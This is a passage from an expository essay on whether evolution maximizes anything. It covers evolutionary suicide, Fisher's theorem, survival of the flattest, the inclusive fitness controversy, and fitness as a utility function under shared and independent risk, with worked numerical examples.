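and shrinks whenever the sum is less than zero. In other words, the effects of all the environments that the residents can create must fit on one scale from bad to good, and the scale must be the same for every type. If crowding kills only newborns, the scale is the proportion p of newborns that survive. Early breeders grow when ln 2 + ln p is positive and late breeders when ln 3 + ln p is positive, so late breeders have the higher score. When crowding also affects yearly survival, one scale is no longer enough, because late breeders have to survive an extra year.

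Whenever such a score exists, evolution also makes the environment as bad as possible. Residents have zero growth, so ψ(X) = −φ(E), and a resident with a higher score must live in a worse environment. When late breeders replace early breeders, newborn survival falls from a half to a third. If a single food limits the population, the type that can survive on the least food wins. Gyllenberg and colleagues describe the end result as the worst attainable world, inhabited by the types that can just cope with it.

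The score itself may depend on how crowding affects births and deaths, a detail that a biologist could easily overlook. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann studied an animal that matures at age T and then produces young at a rate of T − 1 a year, so maturing later makes it more fertile. Suppose that the death rate without crowding is 0.25 a year at all ages. Their formulas then give a best age for maturing of 5 years if crowding cuts everyone's birth rate by the same proportion, about 3.1 years if it raises the death rate equally at all ages, and about 2.4 years if it adds deaths only among juveniles. Each of the three cases has a different optimization principle.

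Biologists nevertheless often predict behaviour well by assuming that animals maximize some simple quantity. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that this works because an evolutionarily stable strategy is the best one in the environment it creates, so a biologist who measures the current environment can work out which strategy to expect. The method is much less useful for predicting the effects of a new fishing regime or a warmer climate, because evolution would then change the environment too.

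### Evolutionary suicide

Selection can drive a population to extinction, a process that biologists call evolutionary suicide. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, modelled consumers that harvest a living resource, which can't replace itself once it becomes too sparse. A mutant's invasion fitness in their model is

e × h × N − m − c,

where h is its harvesting effort, N is the average density of the resource, e is the efficiency with which it turns food into offspring, m is its ordinary death rate and c is its death rate from competition with other consumers. However scarce the food is, a mutant that harvests harder gets more of it. Selection therefore always favours more effort, until the resource collapses and the consumers starve. Every mutant that spread on the way had a positive invasion fitness.

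Showing that selection maximizes something is no evidence that the population will survive. If c is zero, the model has an optimization principle, because the type that harvests hardest can live on the least food and always wins. Parvinen and Dieckmann found that the consumers can still drive themselves extinct. As harvesting intensifies, the numbers of consumers and resource begin to swing. In one of their examples, the resource can't recover once it falls below an eighth of its uncrowded density, and the swings eventually take it below that level.

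*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes a similar process in soil microbes. The microbes release enzymes that break down dead matter into food, which any microbe nearby can absorb. In a large, isolated population, a mutant that invests less in enzymes always grows faster, so selection erodes enzyme production until the population dies out. In smaller populations, chance sometimes lets the more cooperative microbes take over.

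Most of the evidence comes from models like these, and *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores* notes that evolutionary suicide has received little empirical study. In one experiment, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) used the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells cooperate to form spores when they starve. They mixed normal cells with "cheater" strains that exploited them, then put the mixtures through repeated rounds of starvation and growth. Some mixtures died out, in others the cheaters persisted, and in others only the normal cells survived.

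Evidence from nature is less direct. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large bodies in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that selection may favour in individuals even though they raise the species' risk of extinction. It is hard to show that selection for such a trait caused an extinction, because the species may have died out for another reason.

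### What Fisher's theorem claims

In 1930 Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Price showed in 1972 that the theorem is true but covers only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that selection produces by changing gene frequencies, with the effects of the genes held fixed. This part equals the genetic variance in fitness, counting only gene effects that add together, so it can't be negative. The theorem leaves out the effect of a changing environment, even when selection itself causes the change. It therefore doesn't imply that populations keep getting fitter, though many biologists read it that way.

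Suppose trees in a wood reproduce asexually and compete for light. A short tree produces 10 seeds if all the others are short and 4 if all are tall. A tall tree produces 12 seeds among short trees and 8 among tall ones. Between these extremes, each type's seed count changes linearly with the share of tall trees. When half the trees are tall, tall trees produce 10 seeds, short trees produce 7, and the mean is 8.5. Tall trees then make up 50% × 10/8.5, or about 59%, of the next generation.

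If the yields stayed at 10 and 7, the mean would rise by 0.26 to 8.76. Fisher's theorem describes this part of the change, which equals the variance, 2.25, divided by the mean, 8.5. (We divide by the mean because the trees reproduce in separate generations.) But the extra tall trees shade all the trees, and the actual mean falls to 8.34. Once all the trees are tall, the mean is 8 seeds, down from its original 10.

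Counting surviving offspring instead of seeds would hide the decline. If the wood has room for a fixed number of trees, each tree leaves one successor on average throughout. Mean fitness in this sense can't rise or fall for long in any population of steady size, so it can't be what evolution maximizes.

### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can also lower mean fitness, because most mutations that affect reproduction are harmful. At high mutation rates, it can change which type wins. Biologists often picture genotypes as points on a landscape, with similar genotypes close together and height showing how fast each one reproduces. A genotype on a tall, narrow peak reproduces quickly, but most of its mutants fall far below it. A genotype on a low, broad peak reproduces more slowly, but its mutants reproduce almost as fast as it does.

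Suppose that a type on a narrow peak leaves three offspring, and any mutation is fatal. A type on a broad peak leaves two, and only one mutation in five is fatal, while the rest have no effect. If each offspring has U new mutations on average, occurring at random, the numbers of viable offspring are

narrow peak: 3 × e^(−U)

broad peak: 2 × e^(−U/5).

With U = 0.1, these are about 2.7 and 2.0, so the narrow peak is better. With U = 1, they are about 1.1 and 1.6, so the broad peak is better. The advantage switches from the narrow peak to the broad one at U = 0.51.

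Wilke and colleagues (2001) called this "survival of the flattest" and demonstrated it with computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. They selected twelve pairs of programs in which one copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the other. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

Sanjuán and colleagues (2007) obtained the same reversal with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. The population that replicated faster won under standard conditions, but the one that tolerated mutations better won when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations. Codoñer and colleagues (2006) had already found a similar reversal in viroids, which are small infectious RNA molecules, when they exposed infected chrysanthemum plants to ultraviolet light.

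Unlike the lizards' cycle, these results are compatible with a single score at any given mutation rate. The score is the long-run growth rate of a genotype together with all its mutants, so it belongs to a family of related genotypes. A virologist who measured only how fast the original genotype replicates would predict the wrong winner at high mutation rates.

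## Do organisms act as if they maximized inclusive fitness?

Many animals help their relatives in ways that reduce their own survival or reproduction. Worker ants are often sterile and spend their lives raising their mother's young, so they can't be acting as if they maximized the number of their own offspring. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Many biologists who study behaviour now assume that animals in general act as if they maximized inclusive fitness.

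### Hamilton's definition

To define inclusive fitness, Hamilton started with the number of offspring an animal raises to adulthood. He then removed the effects of other animals, so offspring the animal owes to their help don't count. Finally, he added the animal's own effects on how many offspring other animals raise, multiplying each effect by the animal's relatedness to the one affected. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins.

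Suppose a bird raises four young, two of which would have starved if a helper hadn't fed them. The bird helps her full sister raise six young instead of three. Her inclusive fitness is 4 − 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5.

People often define inclusive fitness more loosely, as an animal's own offspring plus its relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness. By this definition the bird scores 4 + ½ × 6 = 7. The two young that the helper saved count twice, once for the bird and once for the helper. The bird's score also includes three nieces and nephews that her sister would have raised anyway.

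*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes how double counting misleads biologists who study species in which some animals delay breeding to help raise relatives' young. A bird that helps now may later breed and receive help, because the birds around it tend to carry the same genes for helping. Biologists who credit the bird with both the help it gives and the help it gets will overestimate the advantage of helping.

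Biologists can also predict evolution by counting all of an animal's own offspring, including those it has because others helped it, and leaving out its effects on others. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (a 2016 review) notes that this measure, called neighbour-modulated fitness, usually predicts the same change as inclusive fitness. But inclusive fitness is the more natural candidate for an objective, because an animal can in principle control its effects on itself and others but doesn't decide how much help it receives.

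### Hamilton's rule in a helping game

In *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) tested inclusive fitness as a candidate objective in a simple model. Asexual animals meet in pairs, and each animal's genes determine whether it helps its partner. A helper loses c offspring and its partner gains b. In this model, relatedness r is the probability that a helper's partner also helps, minus the probability that a non-helper's partner helps.

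Suppose that each animal would have two offspring if nobody helped. The average numbers are then

helpers: 2 − c + b × (chance that a helper's partner helps)

non-helpers: 2 + b × (chance that a non-helper's partner helps).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives rb − c. Helping therefore spreads when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. If b = 3, c = 1, r = ½ and half the population helps, a helper has a 75% chance of meeting another helper and a non-helper has a 25% chance. Helpers average 3.25 offspring and non-helpers 2.75, so helpers become more common. As long as r stays the same, they keep spreading until everyone helps.

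Okasha and Martens imagined two rational players in the same game and gave them various scores to maximize. A score counts as the animals' apparent goal if the game's Nash equilibria, in which neither player can do better by switching alone, match the outcomes of natural selection. One score, from a 1979 paper by the biologist Alan Grafen, is a weighted average of what an animal would get if its partner copied its choice, with weight r, and what it gets from its partner's actual choice, with weight 1 − r.

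The table gives the change in each score when b = 3, c = 1 and r = ½.

| Score | Help a partner who helps | Don't help a partner who helps | Help a partner who doesn't | Don't help a partner who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own offspring | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Hamilton's inclusive fitness | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Own offspring plus half the partner's | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grafen's 1979 score | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

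A player that counts only its own offspring never helps, so this score fails. Under each of the other three scores, helping is better than not helping by 0.5, which equals rb − c, whatever the partner does. The animals behave as if they maximized inclusive fitness, but they also behave as if they maximized Grafen's score, so we can't tell from their behaviour which description is right.

The third score counts offspring twice, but it still leads to the right choice because the extra amount is the same whether or not the animal helps. Double counting misleads us when we instead compare the average scores of helpers and non-helpers. If the cost of helping rises to 1.8 and half the population still helps, helpers leave 2.45 offspring on average and non-helpers 2.75, so helping declines. But if we add half of the partner's offspring, helpers score about 4.3 and non-helpers 3.5, and we would wrongly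 predict that helping spreads. Helpers score well partly because their partners tend to be helpers too.

### When two helpers earn a bonus

The match between selection and inclusive fitness depends on whether each animal's help has the same effect regardless of what its partner does. Suppose instead that animals help by digging a burrow, and that when both partners dig, the burrow is better and each has 0.4 extra offspring. Let b = 2, c = 1.5 and r = ½.

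| Advantage of helping over not helping | Helpers nearly universal, or partner helps | Helpers very rare, or partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (own offspring of each type) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Own offspring plus half the partner's | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Grafen's 1979 score | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Selection eliminates helpers no matter how common they are. But two players who each count half of the other's offspring in their own score would keep helping once both had started, because stopping would lower that score by 0.1.

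Their score is wrong because it miscounts the bonus. When the partner is already digging, joining in brings each animal 0.4, so the score adds 0.6, which is the helper's own 0.4 plus half of the partner's. Only the helper's own 0.4 affects selection. When the partner isn't digging, the score omits the bonus, although a rare helper has an even chance of meeting another helper and so gains 0.2 on average.

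Helpers may also interfere with each other. If b = 4, c = 1 and each player loses an extra 1.6 offspring when both help, selection leads to a stable mixture with 25% helpers. Players with Grafen's score would also help 25% of the time, but players who counted half of each other's offspring would help about 42% of the time.

Biologists can keep Hamilton's rule in such games by replacing b and c with B and C, the average effects of helping in the current population, which they estimate by regression. Helping then spreads exactly when rB > C. In the burrow game, rB − C is −0.3 when helpers are rare and −0.1 when they are nearly universal, so the rule correctly predicts that helping won't spread in either case. But Okasha and Martens object to using B and C in an animal's goal because they change as helpers become more or less common. If we could change the goal whenever gene frequencies changed,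 we could trivially find one that fitted the behaviour.

Grafen's score requires only fixed payoffs and a fixed r. Paternotte (2020) shows in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* that it works in every symmetric two-player game with two actions. He also objects that the score was a lucky guess, because the method provides no way to choose which score to try next when one fails.

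Paternotte offers a game with three actions as a counterexample. Under Grafen's score, two players who both take the most cooperative action are always in equilibrium, but Paternotte says that whether this action is evolutionarily stable depends on relatedness. His calculations don't seem to support this. They show that relatedness changes how common the cooperative type must be before it spreads, but this threshold exceeds one half only if relatedness is negative. A population made up almost entirely of cooperators therefore resists both other types, as Grafen's score predicts. This evidence doesn't settle whether the score fails in larger games.

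### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) tried to show in general that selection leads animals to act as if they maximized inclusive fitness, even though they perform many kinds of social action towards many others. The paper is part of his Formal Darwinism project, which connects the equations for how gene frequencies change with the mathematics of optimization.

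He begins with the Price equation. In this equation, if parents pass on their genes fairly, the change in a gene's frequency is the covariance between carrying the gene and number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. He writes each animal's number of offspring as a baseline plus contributions from itself and others. He then regroups the contributions by the animal that caused them and weights them by relatedness. The resulting equation contains each animal's inclusive fitness effect and a remainder that is zero or small if we define relatedness suitably.

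Grafen describes an ideal decision-maker who has correct beliefs about what situations may arise, updates them on new information, and chooses the action with the highest average inclusive fitness. He then proves, broadly, that selection always changes gene frequencies toward higher inclusive fitness, and that each animal acts as this decision-maker would if the population is in equilibrium and no feasible mutation can spread.

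These links hold for very general kinds of inheritance and any kind of uncertainty, but they need strong assumptions about social life. The effects of different animals on one individual must simply sum. The value of help must depend only on the helper, not on how well the recipient can use it. All individuals must face the same set of problems, and a behaviour's success can't depend on how common it is. Grafen himself says that additivity is generally unrealistic. The proof doesn't cover the burrow game, because digging is worth more to a partner who also digs.

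The links also don't imply that animals become better at maximizing inclusive fitness over time. For instance, if the most successful animals carry two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version and do worse.

Grafen later claimed that the project supports a general expectation that organisms come close to maximizing fitness. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, Birch (2019) objects that the framework assumes perfect transmission of genes, without mutation, and so describes a world in which complex adaptations could never build up. It also allows kinds of inheritance that would severely limit improvement. This objection seems right, because showing that organisms maximize fitness when nothing better can spread does not show that populations reach that state.

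Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, doubt that the proof even covers help among relatives. As they read it, Grafen considers a single animal switching to a new behaviour while all others stay the same, so the spread of the gene for that behaviour depends only on the cost to that animal. To recover Hamilton's rule, one must also assume that its relatives switch with a probability equal to their relatedness. They admit they may not fully understand Grafen's argument.

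### Objectives that nobody controls

Lehmann and Rousset accept that we can often write down some objective that evolved behaviour maximizes. In one of their models, each animal sacrifices itself with probability z, and the survivors leave more offspring if their neighbours were willing to do the same. An animal's expected number of offspring is proportional to

(1 − its own z) × (1 + a × its neighbours' z),

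where a measures the benefit of sacrifice. If a = 4 and relatedness is ½, small mutations will move the population towards z = 1/6. This value maximizes

ln(1 − z) + ½ ln(1 + 4z).

Neither term counts births or deaths, and the total isn't any animal's fitness. With its neighbours' behaviour held fixed, an animal would leave the most offspring by never sacrificing itself. If all the animals had the same z, their average number of offspring would be highest at z = 3/8. The objective correctly describes where evolution stops, but a biologist would have had to work out that outcome before writing the objective down.

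The objective is easier to interpret when the costs and benefits of a behaviour are additive. It is then the benefit to others, multiplied by relatedness, minus the cost to the animal itself. Even then, maximizing it may leave the population worse off. Suppose a mutation gives its carrier one extra offspring but costs a neighbour three, and relatedness is ¼. The inclusive fitness effect is 1 − ¾ = 0.25, so the mutation spreads even though each carrier reduces the total number of offspring by two. As with Fisher's theorem, selection can increase a quantity while average reproduction falls.

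It is harder to say what organisms act as if they maximize when animals live in small groups and some offspring stay at home. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) modelled groups of N adults whose offspring either compete for breeding places at home or move to another group. A rare mutation's success depends on how many other carriers live in the same group, which depends on how earlier carriers reproduced. The researchers found no simple individual goal that matches the outcome of selection in general.

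A simple goal does emerge when selection is weak. The number of carriers living together is then almost the same as it would be for a mutation with no effect at all. If one adult dies at a time in each group and a share m of offspring leaves home, relatedness within the group is

r = (1 − m)/(1 − m + Nm).

In groups of ten, this is about 0.47 if one offspring in ten leaves and 0.09 if half of them do. Lehmann and colleagues show that, under weak selection, individuals act as if they cared about three things: their own material payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone acted as they do (called Kantian morality in the paper), and doing better than their neighbours, who compete with them for the same breeding places. A biologist who assumed that animals only wanted to benefit their relatives would miss this rivalry.

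In *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, Lehmann and Rousset (2019) reached a similar result for populations with different classes, such as queens and workers or males and females. When no mutant can invade, the behaviour of each class maximizes a version of inclusive fitness, given what the others do. But this version is defined for all the carriers of a gene in that class together, and it depends on events in earlier generations that no living animal can change. Under weak selection we can ignore those events, and each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness when everyone else does too.

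### The dispute over generality

Critics have argued that biologists should stop using inclusive fitness. After Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked the theory in 2010, more than a hundred biologists signed a reply saying that inclusive fitness theory was as general as the theory of natural selection. *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (Allen, Nowak and Wilson, 2013) answered that this generality was empty.

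They argue that Hamilton's original definition is meaningful but requires effects on fitness to be additive, which they often aren't. For example, a queen's reproduction might require several specialized groups of workers to coordinate, and experiments with microbes have found non-additive effects. The regression version of Hamilton's rule applies to any change in gene frequency, but only because one calculates B and C from the change itself. Researchers who studied *Escherichia coli* strains that cooperate to resist an antibiotic concluded that measuring B, C and r in one population did not let them predict what would happen if that population's structure changed.

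Allen and colleagues add that regression may misidentify a behaviour. In one example, a jealous animal seeks out a neighbour that would otherwise have five offspring and attacks it. The jealous animal loses its only offspring as a result, and the neighbour has four instead of five. Since four is still more than average, having a jealous partner is associated with high fitness, so the regression classifies the attack as help that lowers the helper's own fitness.

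Wild and West reply that they first assume a behaviour has certain effects, following Hamilton's causal definition, and then use regression to describe those effects, not to discover causes. A biologist who knew that the attacks did harm would therefore not call them help. This answers the example, but Wild and West also concede that we must already know what a behaviour is for, because the regression can't tell us.

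The two sides partly defend different claims. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that Hamilton's rule is a statistical result about a population, while inclusive fitness is a causal property of an individual organism. The rule can be completely general even if individuals don't maximize anything. Allen and colleagues are right that the defenders' general rule doesn't supply a general objective. They go too far if they mean that finding any as-if objective requires additive effects, since Grafen's 1979 score works in the burrow game.

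### Should help received count?

Fromhage and Jennions agree with the critics that Hamilton's definition fails to predict how animals behave, but they want to repair it. Wild and West discuss one of their examples, a species that breeds in pairs. One member of each pair breeds and the other helps. The breeder produces two offspring with a helper and none without one. The first member of a pair chooses its role, and the second must take the other.

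If we remove all help received, the first member scores zero for breeding, because it owes both offspring to its helper. It scores 2r for helping, so it should always prefer to help. This is wrong, because an animal's own offspring normally carry more of its genes than its partner's offspring do. Fromhage and Jennions therefore propose "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the benefits and costs an animal receives from others. The first member now scores 2 for breeding and 2r for helping, so breeding is better unless the two animals are clones.

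Wild and West respond that Hamilton meant to remove only the social effects peculiar to an individual's surroundings, such as having relatives who help more than average. Effects that everyone normally experiences are included. By this reasoning, the breeder is still credited with its two offspring, because every breeder in the species has a helper. The same holds for an animal deciding whether to leave home. Its chance of winning a breeding place at home depends on the usual competition, so a calculation that ignored all social effects would make no sense.

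This version agrees with population genetics, but it's harder to find in Hamilton's writing. He said to remove "all components" due to the social environment, which sounds more like the reading that Wild and West reject. Wild and West also object that nobody has given folk inclusive fitness a proper mathematical definition, that it doesn't predict the direction of selection by itself, and that it gives correct answers in some models only because two errors cancel.

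An agent choosing between two actions can use folk inclusive fitness more easily, because it can count all of its own offspring without knowing how much help is normal. But folk inclusive fitness can rank types in a population wrongly. In the helping game, when helping reduces the helper's own offspring by 1.8, helpers have a higher average folk score than non-helpers (3.95 versus 2.75), even though selection eliminates the helpers.

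### A test for small improvements

Birch accepts that inclusive fitness is often a poor predictor of changes in gene frequency, but he defends it as a standard for what counts as an improvement while a complex trait evolves through many small mutations. This process takes longer than the spread of a single gene but usually happens within one species. Birch calls this timescale the evolutionary medium term.

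Suppose a bird's behaviour evolves in three stages. Mutations first make it better at feeding itself, then make it give more food to its relatives, and finally reduce the effort of giving it. Inclusive fitness correctly predicts that selection favours the mutations in all three stages. The number of the bird's own offspring fails as a standard in the second stage, because the favoured mutations reduce it, and the number of its relatives' offspring fails in the first and third.

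Small mutations also make it more reasonable to assume that fitness effects simply add together. Birch considers animals that give alarm calls. A caller reveals its position to predators and so benefits less from the calls of others, so the value of a call depends on whether the recipient also calls. But suppose a mutation raises the probability of calling by only 0.01. Its ordinary costs and benefits are proportional to 0.01, while the extra effect when two mutants meet is proportional to 0.01², or 0.0001. We can ignore the extra effect and still correctly predict the direction of selection, unless the ordinary costs and benefits almost cancel.

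The burrow game shows the strength and limits of this defence. Suppose the residents always dig, and mutants appear that dig less often. A mutant that digs 99% of the time leaves slightly fewer offspring than the residents, as the players who counted half of each other's offspring would expect. The same is true of every mutant that digs more than half the time. But mutants that dig less than half the time leave more offspring than the residents, and one that never digs leaves 0.1 more. An agent that used inclusive fitness to judge small changes would therefore be right to keep digging, but it couldn't rely on the same score to judge a large change.

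How much this matters depends on the size of the mutations that build adaptations. Fisher compared evolution to focusing a microscope by turning its knob at random. A tiny turn has about an even chance of improving the focus, while a large one will probably overshoot. Birch notes that this picture is complicated by Kimura's point that chance often eliminates mutations with small effects, even helpful ones. Another complication is Orr's later finding that the early steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought, with smaller steps becoming typical as the population gets closer. Inclusive fitness should therefore be most reliable when evolution is refining a trait that already works fairly well.

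Birch doesn't claim that animals usually reach the optimum. Useful mutations may be too rare, chance may eliminate them, or the environment may change before enough of them have spread. Only studies of real populations can show how often animals reach the optimum.

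## Can fitness serve as a utility function?

An animal's choices are mostly gambles, because the number of young it raises also depends on food, weather and predators. Decision theorists describe a choice between gambles with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent ranks gambles, or lotteries, by their expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. For example, if £0 has a utility of 0, £50 a utility of 7 and £100 a utility of 10, the agent prefers a certain £50 to a coin toss for £100, because the coin toss has an expected utility of only 5.

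Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The most disputed rule is the independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a 10% chance of tea to a 10% chance of coffee, if the other 90% is the same in both cases.

If fitness is to be an animal's utility, the obvious outcomes to score are numbers of offspring.

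### One lottery with two results

Suppose that members of a gambling type each leave one offspring or four, with equal probability, while members of a safe type average 2.2 in every generation. If each gambler's luck is independent, about half of a large population of gamblers leaves one offspring and half leaves four, so the type grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation. After twenty generations, the ratio of gamblers to safe types has risen 13-fold. If all gamblers share the same luck in each generation, the type's geometric mean fitness is √(1 × 4) = 2. After ten good generations and ten bad ones, the ratio has fallen to about a seventh of its starting value.

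In both cases, each gambler has an even chance of one or four offspring. A utility function that depends only on the number of its own offspring must therefore rank the two options the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The gamble has the higher expected utility if utility equals the number of offspring (2.5 against 2.2), but the lower if utility is the natural logarithm of that number (0.69 against 0.79).

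Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, studied environments that contain both kinds of luck. The type that selection favours is less averse to independent risk than to risk that everyone shares. If the environment is in state s with probability p(s), and r(s) is the average number of offspring that members of a type leave in that state, the favoured type has the highest value of

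Σ p(s) ln r(s).

We average over individual luck first, then take logarithms, then average over the states. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and each gambler has an 80% chance of leaving four offspring in a good year and a 20% chance in a bad one. Gamblers then average 3.4 offspring in good years and 1.6 in bad ones, so their type grows by √(3.4 × 1.6), or about 2.33, and beats the safe type. It would lose if the chance of four offspring were above about 90% in good years and below about 10% in bad ones, even though each individual's overall chance would still be 50%.

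Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, and some biologists and economists have seen an evolutionary basis for it in this kind of result. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, points out that the logarithm of offspring number is the correct utility function only when all the risk is shared, and offspring number itself only when none of it is. When some risk is shared and some is not, no utility function of an animal's own offspring number always gives the right answer.

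Robson's criterion can even favour a gamble that looks worse to every individual. In one lottery, everyone leaves nine offspring or everyone leaves one, with equal probability. In another, each individual independently leaves 8.5 or one, also with equal probability. An individual who cares only about its own offspring should prefer the first lottery, because the odds are the same and the better outcome is nine instead of 8.5. But in the long run, a type that takes the first lottery grows by a factor of 3 per generation, while a type that takes the second grows by 4.75.

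The contrast between shared and independent risk is smaller when animals breed continuously. Suppose a population's growth rate alternates between 0.2 in good years and 0 in bad years. Over two years, the population grows exactly as much as one with a steady rate of 0.1, so the shared variation does not reduce growth. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* separates such variation in birth and death rates from natural disasters, which cut the population suddenly. It represents the best behaviour by a utility with one term for each kind of shared risk, and the term for varying rates is an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

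### Flipping coins

When the gamblers all win or lose together, even the safe type isn't the best possible. Like Cohen's seeds, a type whose members each gamble with a probability of 31% hedges its bets, and it grows by a factor of about 2.245, slightly more than the safe type's 2.2.

Cooper and Kaplan described this strategy in 1982 as adaptive coin-flipping. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, illustrates it with rabbits that live where half the winters are snowy. White rabbits triple in number in snowy winters and stay steady in others, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten winters, five of them snowy, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold. A population that is half white and half dark at the start of every winter doubles each year and grows 1,024-fold.

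If rabbits simply inherited their colour, the population would not stay evenly mixed, because a snowy winter would leave far more white rabbits than dark ones. Cooper suggests that the genes could instead fix only the probability of each colour, with chance events in development determining each rabbit's colour. Every generation would then start with the right mixture.

The mixture can include a colour that does worse on average. If dark rabbits only double in snowless winters, a dark population grows 32-fold in the same ten years. But a population that is three-quarters white and one-quarter dark grows 298-fold, more than the 243-fold growth of an all-white one. Cooper calls this "coin-flipping altruism", since the dark rabbits accept poorer prospects for the good of the population.

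*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) uses the same mechanism to explain probability matching. People who repeatedly guess the result of a biased coin often guess heads about as often as it comes up, though they would be right more often if they always guessed the likelier side. In the model, every individual chooses action a or action b. In 60% of generations, a yields three offspring and b yields none, and in the other 40% the reverse happens. A type grows fastest if its members choose a 60% of the time, for the same reason that Kelly's gambler puts 60% of her money on a horse that wins 60% of its races. An individual that always chose a would leave 1.8 offspring on average, while one that matches the probabilities leaves 1.56, because it chooses the successful action only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But a type that always chose a would die out the first time a yielded no offspring,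 while the matching type grows by about 53% per generation. If each individual's luck were independent, selection would favour always choosing a.

Exact matching is optimal only for special payoffs, such as those in which the wrong action yields nothing. In Cooper's last example, the rabbits should be white 75% of the time, although only half the winters are snowy. In general, selection favours randomizing in this model when neither action has a clear advantage, meaning that the average ratio of a's yield to b's and the average ratio of b's yield to a's are both above one.

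Experimenters have observed matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates as well as people, and Brennan and Lo suggest that it may have an ancient common origin. The model shows that selection could produce this behaviour, but not that it did. Wrong guesses in a laboratory don't affect how many offspring a subject has, and we don't know whether the choices that shaped these animals' ancestors mostly involved shared risks. Subjects also often depart from exact matching. The model allows for this, but we can't use it to predict which departures to expect without a record of the ancestral payoffs.

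Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the model to copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest, and only copies that chose the rewarded action are copied again. The line of copies grows fastest if each copy chooses the task 80% of the time, although each is then rewarded only 68% of the time. The result assumes that all copies face the same rewarded action and that a wrong choice leaves no copies.

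A single utility function doesn't produce such mixtures reliably, because identical agents with the same strict preference all make the same choice. Heller and Nehama, in *Evolutionary foundation for heterogeneity in risk aversion*, show that a population with varied attitudes to shared risk can. The most tolerant members should value a gamble at its arithmetic mean and the most cautious at its harmonic mean. For an even chance of one or four offspring, these are 2.5 and 1.6. They found that a simple spread of attitudes between these extremes comes close to the optimum. If the safe option gives 2.2 offspring, about 30% of such a population would gamble, compared with the ideal 31%.

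### Counting offspring relative to everyone else's

We can rescue expected utility by changing what the utility function scores. Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, proposed in 1999 that individuals act as if they maximized their expected share of the next generation. One offspring in a generation of ten makes up 10% of it, whereas a thousand offspring in a generation of a million make up 0.1%. The score is

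Σ p(s) r(s)/R(s),

where R(s) is the average number of offspring in the whole population in state s. The following table gives this score for the gamble with shared luck.

| Share of the population that gambles | Score for gambling | Score for playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 31% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Almost all | 1.00 | 1.38 |

An individual should gamble when few others do and play safe when most others gamble. When 31% of the population gambles, the share that maximizes long-run growth, the two options are equally good. If luck is independent across individuals, R is the same every year in a large population, so the score ranks options by their ordinary average number of offspring, and gambling is always the better option.

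The same calculation shows that Cooper's rabbits only appear altruistic. When three-quarters of the rabbits are white, the population multiplies by 2.5 in snowy years and by 1.25 in others. A white rabbit's expected relative success is ½ × 3/2.5 + ½ × 1/1.25 = 1, and a dark rabbit's is ½ × 1/2.5 + ½ × 2/1.25 = 1. Dark rabbits leave fewer descendants on average, but they leave more in years when the population is smaller and each descendant makes up a larger share of it. Grafen concludes that neither form sacrifices itself for the other.

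Grafen also denies that selection makes individuals averse to variance in their own number of offspring. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and each young animal is suited to only one of them and dies in the other. One type of mother always produces half of each kind. Each mother of the other type in effect tosses a coin to decide whether her whole brood is suited to wet years or to dry ones. She keeps all of her young or none, but in a large population both types keep half their young every year and grow equally fast. The variance that matters is in the number of offspring of the whole genotype, and Grafen objects that a genotype doesn't make decisions. His objection holds for animals such as rabbits, but a breeder or programmer who sets one policy for many copies does decide for all of them, and can use their joint growth as the objective.

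Grafen's score assumes that if mutation can produce two strategies, it can also produce every mixture of them. He describes this assumption as untrue but often reasonable. When it fails, the score can mislead. If every animal either always gambles or always plays safe, and luck is shared, gamblers become about 9% less common relative to safe animals in a typical generation and will almost certainly disappear. The table suggests instead that each type would spread when rare and the two would coexist.

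### What the repair costs

To maximize relative fitness, an agent has to know what everybody else is doing. In the table, the odds and the offspring numbers stay the same while the best choice changes from gambling to playing safe. An animal would have to keep track of how many others were gambling and whether their luck would coincide with its own. Okasha thinks this is probably impossible for most organisms.

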